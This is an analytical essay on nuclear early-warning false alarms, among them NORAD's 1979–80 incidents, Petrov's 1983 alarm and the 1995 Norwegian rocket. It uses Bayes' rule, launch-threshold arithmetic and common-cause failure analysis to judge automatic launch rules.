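According to the National Security Archive, engineers had been testing NORAD's new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The Archive says newspapers distorted this when they reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. Nobody ever found out exactly how the failure happened. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that his investigators could not reproduce it, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Months earlier, with the cause unknown, Brown had claimed a lot for a new procedure. He assured Carter that a recurrence was impossible because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance warning.

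A better remedy was to stop testing on the live system. Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre outside the mountain that houses NORAD's command post.

An automatic rule's response would have depended on where it took its readings. If it had read NORAD's processed output, the simulated attack could have made S and R true together (a common-cause failure), and requiring both would have given no protection. If it had read the satellites and radars directly, both conditions would have stayed false.

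### The night of Brzezinski's call

In 1996 Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official who later ran the CIA, published a story he had heard from Brzezinski. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation, and asked for confirmation. Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to report that other warning systems showed no launches.

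The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this call to 9 November 1979. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, and Kimball (2019), in Arms Control Today, date it to 3 June 1980. IPS's reprint of Kimball's article, *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), changes the date to November 1979.

June is the more likely date. The alarm of 3 June began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time and lasted half an hour, and Odom noted that he had monitored that night's conference call. UPI (2019) places the November alarm at 3 a.m. at NORAD in Colorado, which would have been 5 a.m. in Washington. The numbers also fit June better, because SAC's display then showed 200 missiles and later 2,020.

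A June date for the call to Brzezinski would also explain what officials told reporters about the November alert. As summarised in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), they said it had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that they were hiding the call. If the call came seven months later, they may have been telling the truth. The main evidence for November is that Gates blamed an exercise tape, but he or Brzezinski may have mixed up the two alarms. Neither date explains why Odom would have reported an all-out attack when the officers watching the sensors had doubts within minutes.

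### The line-check messages of June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. A single wrong digit could turn a line check into a false warning of an attack.

The false numbers came from a minicomputer that put NORAD's data into message form. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, which replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The fields it changed and the command posts that received the altered messages varied at random. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and never showed the false numbers, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

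Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. The alarm of 3 June was much longer:

- SAC's display showed two submarine missiles, and the count quickly jumped to 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines.
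- After six minutes SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, apparently reported by the BMEWS radars.
- After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display began to show 200. The duty officer called a missile display conference. The screen then showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.
- The Pentagon raised the call to a threat assessment conference and asked NORAD for its judgement. NORAD replied that there was no attack.
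- The conference ended after 32 minutes, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the data differed between posts. SAC had also telephoned NORAD early on and learned that it had no sign of a launch. According to the senators, the Pentagon officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

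A threat assessment conference was itself a signal for the Pacific Command to ready its airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski sent to Brown (Brzezinski 1980), the president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off, but the Pentagon held it there once the false missiles had disappeared from the screen.

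After this alarm, NORAD installed a program to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault recurred, and the program did not stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and the crews started their engines again. The Pentagon convened a missile display conference two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

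An automatic rule based on SAC's main display would have triggered a launch on 3 June before anyone made a phone call. The displays showed both submarine missiles and BMEWS detections, so they could have satisfied even a rule that required reports from two kinds of radar. No launch would have occurred on any of the three days under a rule that used data directly from the sensors.

### What NORAD changed

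According to GAO, NORAD added programs that follow each message through its preparation and check that the output matches the input. It also gave its command post a display of outgoing messages and required its commander to release every warning. Finally, it replaced the blank attack warnings with a standard communications test message, so that a wrong digit in a line check would no longer appear as a number of attacking missiles.

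The last change was the most important because a separate format makes a faulty line check much less likely to look like an attack. The other two changes check for a bad message only after the equipment has produced one. The separate format would have been worth adding even if nobody had found the bad chip, and it was not certain that anyone had. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again.

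SAC also changed its duty officer's instructions. He had been told to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first. This guards against a fault at NORAD, but it uses up some of the few minutes in which bombers can escape a real attack.

The comparison also depended on computers that did not always agree. In 1985 GAO's head told Congress that NORAD and the other command posts still processed data differently and could reach different assessments from the same information. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but about half the differences remained (Bowsher, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985). Disagreement between screens had helped officers recognise the false alarm of June 1980, but it is a less useful clue if screens can also disagree during a real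 attack.

Bowsher told the same hearing that the earlier alarms had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and that false events had not stopped. Hart and Goldwater had insisted that the United States was nowhere near launching a nuclear war in June 1980. Both judgements can be true, because starting a bomber's engines when there is no attack is a premature reaction, but many more decisions lie between that and a launch. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, explained the difference to the secretary of state by comparing the computer to a burglar alarm with no direct role in the decision to retaliate. An automatic rule would give the computer a direct role in that decision.

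The senators worried instead about whether officers busy tracing stray data would recognise a real attack that followed. Brown also wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Odom thought the demand for speed was the deeper problem. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski to build a command system that could survive a large attack and respond later, so that the president would not have to decide in the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

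### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the system's command centre, south of Moscow. His job was to assess the warning and report it to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm.

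Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. He did not fully trust the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds, because radars cannot see a missile until it rises above their horizon, many minutes after launch. Petrov decided after about five minutes, so he was partly guessing, and he became certain only when the missiles' expected arrival time had passed. Investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

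The satellite warning, S, was false, but the computer rated it as highly reliable. The rule "S OR R" would have launched Soviet missiles at the first report. "S AND R" would not have launched them, because radar never detected an attack. Perimeter's rule would not have triggered a launch either, because nothing had exploded.

Much of the story comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. He had no authority to launch weapons, though popular accounts often describe him as the only person who prevented a nuclear war. If he had reported the warning as genuine, the General Staff and the political leaders would still have had to believe it. How they would have judged it is unknown, but they would have had even less time than he did.

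### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar detected the rocket, which in its first minutes flew like a missile launched from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

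The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase that connects a Russian president to his nuclear command. Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in Scientific American in 1997 that Russian officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, only a few minutes before the deadline for responding to an attack.

The small number of missiles had reassured Petrov, but a single missile was less reassuring in this case because Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with one warhead exploding high above the country to disable its radars and communications. A small number of missiles can be evidence against one kind of attack but consistent with the start of another, so a rule that ignores small numbers could miss a real attack.

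Blair and his co-authors used the case to argue for taking missiles off high alert. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet arms-control negotiator, argued the same year that the danger had been much smaller than Western accounts suggested. Sceptics argue that the briefcase is mainly a means of communication, so activating it shows that the president was being consulted but reveals little about how close he was to ordering a launch. Relations with Washington were also fairly good. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and some sceptics suspect that he welcomed a distraction from the war in Chechnya.

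The sceptics are probably right that a launch was unlikely, but the warning reached the president, which no American alarm of 1979 or 1980 did through the conference system. R was true even though there was no attack, so "S OR R" would have triggered a launch. Geoffrey Forden, an analyst of the Russian warning system, argued that Russia's satellites could monitor the American missile fields and detected no attack from them. If so, "S AND R" would have prevented a launch, but only because those satellites were still working, and Russia was struggling to replace them as they failed.

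## Why can an accurate detector be wrong most of the times it reports an attack?

Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning of September 1983 partly because he distrusted the new satellites. He would have had reason to doubt it even if they had been highly accurate. Real attacks are so rare that a detector almost never has one to report, but it can raise a false alarm on any day without one.

In the first minutes after a launch, usually only one kind of detector is available. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a study of weapons that travel part of the way in orbit, describes the American timeline. Satellites detect the rocket's hot plume about a minute after launch. At four minutes, the warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. Radars confirm an intercontinental missile only at about ten minutes.

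### Bayes' rule for a warning

A warning can come about in two ways. Either an attack is under way and the detector catches it, or there is no attack and the detector gives a false alarm. Let b be the base rate, here the probability of an attack on a given day before anyone consults the detector. Let d be the probability that the detector reports a real attack, and f the probability that it gives a false alarm on a day without one. The probability of a correct warning is then b × d, and the probability of a false one is (1 − b) × f. The chance that a warning is right is the share of correct warnings among all warnings:

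P(attack | warning) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The vertical bar means "given", and the formula is Bayes' rule.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in a million, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks. Suppose also that it gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack, so it is correct on 99.99 per cent of those days. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack on average, which the detector would almost certainly report, and about 100 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of its warnings would therefore be right.

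People often miss this because they judge the evidence without considering how common the event is. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) calls this mistake base rate bias and illustrates it with the search for alien radio signals. In the example, an algorithm that is 99.9 per cent accurate sorts a million signals, of which ten are artificial. A careless astronomer would be 99.9 per cent sure that any signal it flags is artificial, but the correct probability is about 1 per cent. An officer can make the same mistake with a report of "high confidence" if the phrase means only that the sensor is working well and the data look like a missile, because that reflects d and f but not b.

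The illustration may assume too few false alarms. Early in the Nixon administration, a White House analyst reported that a new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year, according to the National Security Archive. With that many false alarms and the same base rate of attacks, only about one warning in 2,800 would be right.

Crews who see many false alarms learn to discount new ones. Leber and Pibida (2020) warn in *False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems* that operators may stop responding to alarms that could be valid. In the illustration, a crew that ignored every warning would be right 99 times in 100 but would miss the real attack.

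Better launch sensors would not remove all false alarms, because a launch is not always an attack. As Montoya and Kemp point out in War on the Rocks, satellites and radars cannot detect whether a missile carries an armed warhead. Russia has tested unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, where it also keeps some of its silo-based force. A missile might also launch by accident, and the other side's detectors would then correctly report a launch that nobody had ordered. In January 1984, a guidance computer fault made an American Minuteman III appear to be starting its own launch sequence, and security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied that there had been any real risk. For a rule triggered by launches, f has to include unarmed and accidental launches as well as false alarms caused by sunlight on clouds and faulty chips.

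### What a crisis changes

If the base rate were a hundred times higher, at 1 in 10,000, a million days would contain about 100 attacks. The same detector would report 99 of them and still raise about 100 false alarms, so about half of its warnings would be right.

The change is easier to see in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × d/f

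In the illustration, d/f is 9,900, so a warning raises the odds of an attack from about 1 in a million to about 1 to 100 in peacetime, and from 1 in 10,000 to about even in a crisis.

It is reasonable to take a warning more seriously when the danger has grown, but it is a mistake to treat tension as if it were another detector. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's (2013) study of inadvertent war quotes Blair's account of NORAD doing something close to this. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and a positive indication from any two was enough for high confidence. A crisis and one false alarm could therefore have produced high confidence in an attack. In the illustration, the crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by 100 and the detector's warning multiplies them by 9,900, so giving them equal weight greatly overstates the strength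 of the evidence from the crisis. Strategic intelligence can be much stronger evidence than general tension, for example if a spy reports an order to attack.

A crisis can also make the detector more prone to false alarms. According to Blair, NORAD worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat a failure as a positive sign of attack. If such rules raised the false alarm rate f tenfold, to 1 day in 1,000, a crisis warning in the illustration would be right only 9 per cent of the time.

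### The number nobody can measure

Engineers can estimate d by watching test launches and f by counting false alarms. They cannot estimate b in the same way, because no country has attacked another with nuclear missiles.

Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, tried to estimate a base rate from the history of other wars. Wars between states broke out about once every two years from 1816 to 2007, and from this they calculated an estimated 8.8 per cent chance each year of an attack on NATO countries. They fitted a curve to combat deaths to estimate how likely an attack of a given size would be. They admit their treatment of timing is simplistic.

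How often a warning is right depends heavily on what counts as a nuclear attack. They set the threshold for nuclear war at 100,000 deaths, and their curve gives a chance of about 1 in 49,000 that an attack at least that large happens on any given day. For an attack with more than 100 million deaths, the chance is about 1 in 9 million. With the detector in the illustration, a warning would be right about 17 per cent of the time at the first threshold and 0.1 per cent at the second. No state in their data lost anything like 100 million people, so the estimate for attacks that large comes entirely from extending the curve.

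The other option is to treat b as a degree of belief. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* does this, but notes that the figures may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) applies a similar method to the days before Pearl Harbor, with an analyst who revises the probability of an attack and decides when to alert the leadership. This is more disciplined than a hunch, but if one analyst says 1 in a million and another says 1 in 10,000, they have no record of past attacks that could settle the matter. Moving from the first estimate to the second changes a warning from almost certainly false to as likely true as false.

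### How likely must an attack be to justify a launch?

The earlier threshold for acting on a warning compared F, the cost of a mistaken launch, with M, the cost of holding fire in a real attack. With p as the probability that the attack is real, the same threshold can be written in odds:

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds that the attack is real. Leaders should launch only if those odds exceed the harm from a mistaken launch divided by the harm from holding fire during a real attack.

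M is easy to overstate. It should include only the losses that an early launch would prevent. These are the loss of missiles in their silos, the weaker retaliation that follows, and any damage from enemy weapons that an early launch could have destroyed before use. M should not include deaths caused by warheads already in flight, because those warheads will land whatever the president does.

Forces that can survive a first strike make M smaller, which raises the threshold. Vulnerable silos make M larger and lower the threshold, most of all in a country with few other nuclear weapons. The table's other values are calculated from the illustration's base rates and detection rate and from invented ratios.

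| F divided by M | Probability of attack needed to launch | False alarms allowed, peacetime base rate | False alarms allowed, crisis base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** (retaliation depends on vulnerable silos) | 50% | One in 2,800 years | One in 28 years |
| **10** (a good part of the force survives) | 91% | One in 28,000 years | One in 280 years |
| **100** (nearly all of it survives) | 99% | One in 280,000 years | One in 2,800 years |

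The illustration's detector gives a false alarm about once in 27 years, so it narrowly fails even the easiest of these tests.

Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, built a fuller model of the same choice. They calculated the probabilities of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond under four policies, ranging from launching on the first warning to waiting for impact. They included the survival of American forces, but only in what they called a "very crude" way.

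Launching bombers requires a much lower probability of attack because their crews can turn back. If sending them up needlessly is a thousandth as bad as losing them on the ground, the probability needed is about 0.1 per cent, so even a peacetime warning that is right 1 per cent of the time is enough. This supports SAC's practice of having bomber crews start their engines on doubtful warnings. But Standley and colleagues note that launching the bombers could force the enemy to decide whether to launch its own weapons on warning.

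They conclude that no achievable false-alarm rate would justify launching an unlimited response on warning. They make an exception when sensors can establish the attack's maximum size, for example if satellites detect only ten missiles. This exception is doubtful because they count deaths from the attack as a consequence of not launching, although launching would not prevent those deaths. Ten missiles also could not destroy most of the American silos, so waiting would do little harm.

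### Does prompt launch add anything to deterrence?

Montoya and Kemp compare what the United States would do with and without an option to launch under attack. If the attack is real, it retaliates either way. If the warning is false, a country that waits sees no explosions and launches nothing, but one ready to launch early might fire. So the option adds launches only when the warning is false.

This is right if enough weapons, and enough of the command system, survive to retaliate. In simulations of four Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, each run 10,000 times, every Russian missile was assumed to work perfectly. With one warhead aimed at each silo, about 205 missiles survived. When Russia fired every ballistic missile it had deployed, about 102 survived, and the United States still had about 1,000 warheads on submarine-based missiles.

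They also argue that an early launch would waste most of its missiles. By their count, 300 of the 400 would be aimed at Russian missile silos and nuclear bases, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out attack the Russian silos would be empty, and the 102 surviving missiles could cover the remaining targets. Odom similarly complained in 1979 that the launch-under-attack option in the American war plan was aimed at "empty Soviet silos". The argument is weaker for a smaller attack, because Russia would keep some missiles back and an early launch might destroy them.

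The simulations do not cover the command system. Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* gives the case for launching early on these grounds, arguing that an attack might paralyse command and control and that any later retaliation would be much less effective. If command did collapse, some real attacks would go unanswered, so the option to launch early would add launches in those cases too. But a weak command system could also hinder an early launch. The 1981 Pentagon study could find no procedure fast enough for a close-range submarine attack, and it rated the chances of assured execution "extremely low". The Nautilus essay also imagines an adviser recommending a first strike in the hope of paralysing the enemy's command system and destroying most of its nuclear forces.

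A better reply from defenders of prompt launch is that having the option prevents real attacks. The response to Montoya and Kemp in War on the Rocks argues that the United States should keep its missiles on alert to protect them and to deter an enemy from seriously considering a first strike. It was written after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty limiting both countries' deployed nuclear forces, and raises the concern that setbacks in Ukraine would make Putin rely more on nuclear weapons.

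Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official in the early 1970s, thought the Soviet Union might not strike first if it could see that the United States could launch its Minuteman missiles in time. A 1978 Pentagon study likewise found that a credible ability to launch under attack might deter Soviet leaders by leaving them in "great uncertainty". But the study rejected launch under attack as a way to keep the missile force effective, and said no president should have to decide in a few minutes. Both documents, which are in the National Security Archive collection, treat the option as useful mainly for its effect on Soviet planning.

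The defenders claim that prompt launch lowers b in the formula. In the illustration, if the option prevented every real attack, there would be about 100 false alarms for each attack prevented. If suffering an attack is as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake, the option would then do more good than harm only if leaders launched on fewer than one in 100 false alarms. If it prevented half the attacks, the limit would be one in 200. The defenders can therefore be right only if leaders almost never launch when a warning arrives. No leader has launched on a false alarm so far, but far too few false alarms have reached a leader to establish a rate that low.

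Launch on warning could also raise b. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on Nixon's National Security Council staff, thought it could encourage either side to act rashly in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that American plans to destroy most enemy nuclear weapons before they can be launched give Russia and China a reason to launch sooner if they believe an attack has begun. A false alarm in Moscow or Beijing is then more likely to lead to a real attack on the United States.

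For the United States today, Montoya and Kemp have the stronger case. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept the option but says the country "does not rely on" it for a credible response. An enemy deterred by 1,000 warheads at sea also has little more to fear from the silos. The deterrence argument is stronger for a country whose missiles are nearly all in silos that an enemy could destroy. Such a country also has the lowest threshold for launching, and so the most to lose from a false alarm.

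### Why testing cannot show that false alarms are rare enough

An engineer might build a detector with a false-alarm rate low enough to avoid this problem, but nobody could show by testing that the rate was that low.

If trials are independent and the false-alarm rate per trial is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below some limit L, testers need so many clean trials that a detector with a rate of L would have had no more than a 5 per cent chance of producing them:

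(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / L

Leber and Pibida apply this to the radiation detectors that screen people and vehicles. To show a false alarm rate below 1 in 1,000, a detector must complete 2,995 trials without a false alarm. If it gives one false alarm, it must complete 4,742 trials. For a rate below 1 in a million, the same formula requires about 3 million trials without a false alarm.

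At a border crossing, each passing vehicle is a trial, and a busy crossing can supply thousands quickly. If a trial is a day of watching for missiles, 3 million trials take about 8,200 years. Demonstrating even the illustration's modest false alarm rate of 1 day in 10,000 would take 82 years. Counting hours instead of days doesn't shorten the time, because the permitted rate per hour is 24 times smaller.

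The test is also very hard to pass. A detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 1 in a million would complete 3 million trials without a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would need a rate of about 1 in 58 million.

The calculation assumes that every trial is independent and that the detector stays the same, and neither is true of a warning system. Consecutive days share the same season, sun angle and software faults. After a major software change, earlier days without a false alarm are evidence about a system that no longer exists. Engineers can simulate millions of days, but only under conditions they have thought of. Simulated data can also cause a false alarm, as it did in November 1979.

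A high false alarm rate, however, can be detected quickly. Of the four threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, one followed a real Soviet training launch, but the other three are more than enough to rule out a false alarm rate of 1 day in 10,000 for the American system at that time.

The same arithmetic limits what the absence of nuclear attacks can prove about b. Roughly 24,000 days have passed since the first intercontinental missiles entered service. If the daily chance of an attack had been constant throughout, that record would support a claim that it is below about 1 in 8,000. Both the peacetime and crisis figures in the illustration are below that limit, so the record provides no basis for choosing between them.

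The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) explains that more testing improves knowledge of a detector's error rate but can also uncover unrecognised sources of uncertainty. In the 1970s, analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas called the probability of a false alarm from any one warning system "negligible" and the probability of matching false alarms from two different kinds of system "infinitesimal". No test of practical length could have supported the first claim, and the second also assumed that the two systems would not share a fault.

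## Does adding conditions make a launch rule safer?

McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of matching false alarms from two kinds of warning system "infinitesimal", in effect multiplying one small probability by another. This is correct if the systems fail for unrelated reasons, and confirmation from a second detector can then raise a warning from almost certainly false to almost certainly true. But real warning systems share computers, data lines and buildings, and even a small overlap undoes most of the gain.

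### Error rates under AND, OR and "k of n"

Suppose two detectors have the same detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, and are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. An OR rule then misses an attack only if both detectors miss it.

AND: detection d², false alarms f²

OR: detection 1 − (1 − d)², false alarms 1 − (1 − f)², or nearly 2f

A designer can also require reports from at least k of n detectors. If each reports with probability p, the chance that at least k of them do is

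P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i detectors from n. Setting p to d gives the detection rate, and setting it to f gives the false-alarm rate. OR is "one of n" and AND is "n of n". For two of three, the sum simplifies to 3p² − 2p³.

The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, with a 1 in a million chance of attack per day, a 99 per cent chance of detecting an attack and a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000.

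| Rule | Real attacks missed | Average time between false alarms | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One detector** | 1% | 27 years | 1% |
| **Either of two (OR)** | 0.01% | 14 years | 0.5% |
| **Both of two (AND)** | 2% | 270,000 years | 99% |
| **At least two of three** | 0.03% | 91,000 years | 97% |
| **All three (AND)** | 3% | 2.7 billion years | Over 99.99% |

Requiring two detectors to agree before issuing a warning raises the chance that the warning is right from 1 to 99 per cent, but doubles the number of missed attacks. Requiring any two of three detectors to agree looks better still, because the warnings are nearly as reliable and far fewer attacks are missed than with a single detector.

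In War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, Nuño and Standley describe a drawback of AND rules in the American programme for detecting nuclear explosions from space. If the ground software issues a report only when several sensors agree, it will report fewer real explosions. Insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome". The remedy is to field more sensors. In the table, requiring agreement from two of three sensors instead of two of two cuts the misses from 2 per cent to 0.03 per cent. Nuño and Standley suspect that the programme sometimes requires more agreement than it needs, because suppliers who also do the systems engineering have a reason to specify more of their own products.

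The assumption that sensors fail independently is least plausible when the failure is missing a real attack. An enemy planning a surprise attack will try to blind or confuse every sensor at once, and under an AND rule, which requires all the sensors to report an attack, it has to succeed against only one. Nuño and Standley imagine an adversary persuading American operators that an explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite.

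The 2.7 billion years in the last row is more than half the age of the Earth. No equipment could justify that figure, which comes entirely from assuming that the three detectors' false alarms are independent.

### When one fault reaches both detectors

Suppose instead that 1 per cent of one detector's false alarms also occur in the other. Each detector in the illustration gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, so both give one together on about 1 day in a million. Real attacks are equally rare, so a joint warning is right only about half the time, instead of 99 per cent.

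If β is the share of false alarms that strike both detectors, the joint false-alarm rate is roughly

βf + f²

The first term is the probability of a joint false alarm from a shared fault, and the second is the probability of one from coincidence. When β, which engineers call the beta factor, is 1 per cent, the first term is 1 in a million and the second is 1 in 100 million, so coincidence accounts for only about one joint false alarm in a hundred.

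A fault of this kind, which makes several supposedly separate conditions wrong at once, is called a common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines such events as multiple component failures "from shared root causes". *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), on software in digital control systems, distinguishes the shared cause from the coupling mechanism, the route by which the cause reaches more than one component. In June 1980 the cause was a bad chip, and the coupling mechanism was the single minicomputer that put NORAD's reports of submarine missiles and of intercontinental missiles into message form. Replacing the chip removed one cause, but any other fault in that minicomputer could still have reached both kinds of report.

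In November 1979, test data similarly filled NORAD's display with missiles that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected. Of the three false alarms that reached a threat assessment conference in 1979 and 1980, these two were common-cause failures. This proportion is not surprising, because checking one source against another removes many of the faults confined to one sensor. The false alarms that remain are disproportionately caused by faults that affect both sources.

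A building can also be a shared point of failure. According to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, General Robert Kehler told the Senate that the computers at US Strategic Command's old headquarters needed all three of the building's chillers, with no backup, and that the command suffered significant outages when two water pipes burst in the winter of 2010–11. The instruction, a 2011 manual for missile warning that Hayes obtained in redacted form, includes a contingency plan for losing both of the main sites that process satellite warnings. The command's planners evidently thought a single disaster could disable both.

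Separate equipment can also rely on the same assumptions. Suppose the satellite and radar software each identify a missile by comparing its track with a list of known types, and neither list includes a new research rocket. Both might then classify the rocket as the military missile it most resembles. The second report would seem to confirm the first, although both came from the same gap in the designers' knowledge.

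Some apparent confirmations are merely repetitions. The American system sends a warning over several communications paths in case one fails, so the receiving centre has to delete the duplicates. The instruction also defines a "double release", in which one station reports a single missile under two track numbers. Under a rule that counted messages, either could count as two pieces of evidence.

The crews who send warnings to regional commanders work under a similar limit. In peacetime, an operator has to take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. This guards against an accidental press, but not against an operator who sincerely believes a false reading and will press twice because of it. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may drop the requirement for a second press.

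### What dual phenomenology separates

Dual phenomenology is meant to reduce false alarms by using two kinds of sensor to detect an attack. American satellites detect the infrared signal of a missile while its engines burn, and ground radars track it later in its flight (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Because the sensors measure different things at different times, natural events seldom cause false alarms in both at once.

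Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983. Arms Control Wonk (2008) found a similar glare in other satellite images, taken when the sun, the Earth and the satellite had almost lined up. A radar would not detect the reflection, so a launch rule that also required radar confirmation would guard against this kind of false alarm.

A second sensor of the same kind can also help. The 2011 instruction gives a region its best rating for satellite coverage only if two satellites can view all of it from different angles. A reflection that depends on one satellite's position is unlikely to look the same to the other, but both would detect the heat of a large fire.

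Even two different kinds of sensor can give the same false alarm for a research rocket or an unarmed test missile, because both are real launches. Nuño and Standley describe another pairing, in which infrared sensors track the missile and separate sensors look for a nuclear flash at the end of its track. The flash proves that the warhead was nuclear, but it comes too late for a force that intends to launch before impact.

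The separation can also end soon after the sensors. Hayes notes that one group of satellites and one mission control station serve both the strategic warning system and the system that warns American forces overseas. Because short-range missiles arrive within minutes, regional commanders accept more false reports to get their warnings quickly. Hayes fears that regional errors could spread into strategic warning. The shared equipment makes this possible but does not prove it would happen, because the station sends the two kinds of report over different networks and strategic reports must meet stricter standards. His evidence is also 15 years old, and he acknowledges that the command may have replaced the instruction.

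Sensor coverage can also be incomplete. The instruction rates a sensor system "green" if it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come, which can leave up to a quarter uncovered. A launch from the uncovered part could satisfy one condition but not the other. A strict AND rule would miss that attack, and commanders who knew about the gap would be tempted to accept a single report.

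Short decision times create the same temptation. Barrett and colleagues' Appendix and Supplement draws on older estimates of how much time leaders would have for a decision. For an intercontinental attack on the United States, the most likely figure is about 20 minutes if one family of sensors is enough and about 15 if both must report. For a submarine attack, requiring both reduces the time from about three minutes to none. A confirmation that arrives after the deadline counts as a miss, so the 2 per cent in the table understates how often an AND rule would fail against a nearby submarine.

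The requirement for a second source hardly works against cruise missiles and bombers. Their engines give off little heat compared with a rocket's, as Richter and Tom note, so satellites are a poor second source. Richter and Tom infer that China watches for such weapons to shoot them down, not to trigger a nuclear counterstrike.

### Blair's account of NORAD's rule

Blair's two-of-three rule, in which political tension could supply half of the evidence for an attack, becomes clearer in logical notation. With I standing for a positive indication from strategic intelligence, the rule was

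HIGH CONFIDENCE = (S AND R) OR (S AND I) OR (R AND I)

In calm times I is false, so the rule requires both sensors to agree ("S AND R"). If a crisis makes I true and keeps it true, either sensor alone is enough ("S OR R"). NORAD therefore lost the protection of two-sensor agreement in a crisis, even though nobody had changed the rule.

In the illustration, with a crisis attack chance of 1 in 10,000 per day, a warning under "S OR R" would be right about a third of the time. A warning under "S AND R" would be right about 99 per cent of the time, even if the detectors shared 1 per cent of their false alarms. Blair's rule stopped requiring a joint warning in a crisis, when such a warning deserves the most trust. However, the rule would miss only 0.01 per cent of attacks instead of 2 per cent, which mattered to planners who feared losing the missiles on the ground.

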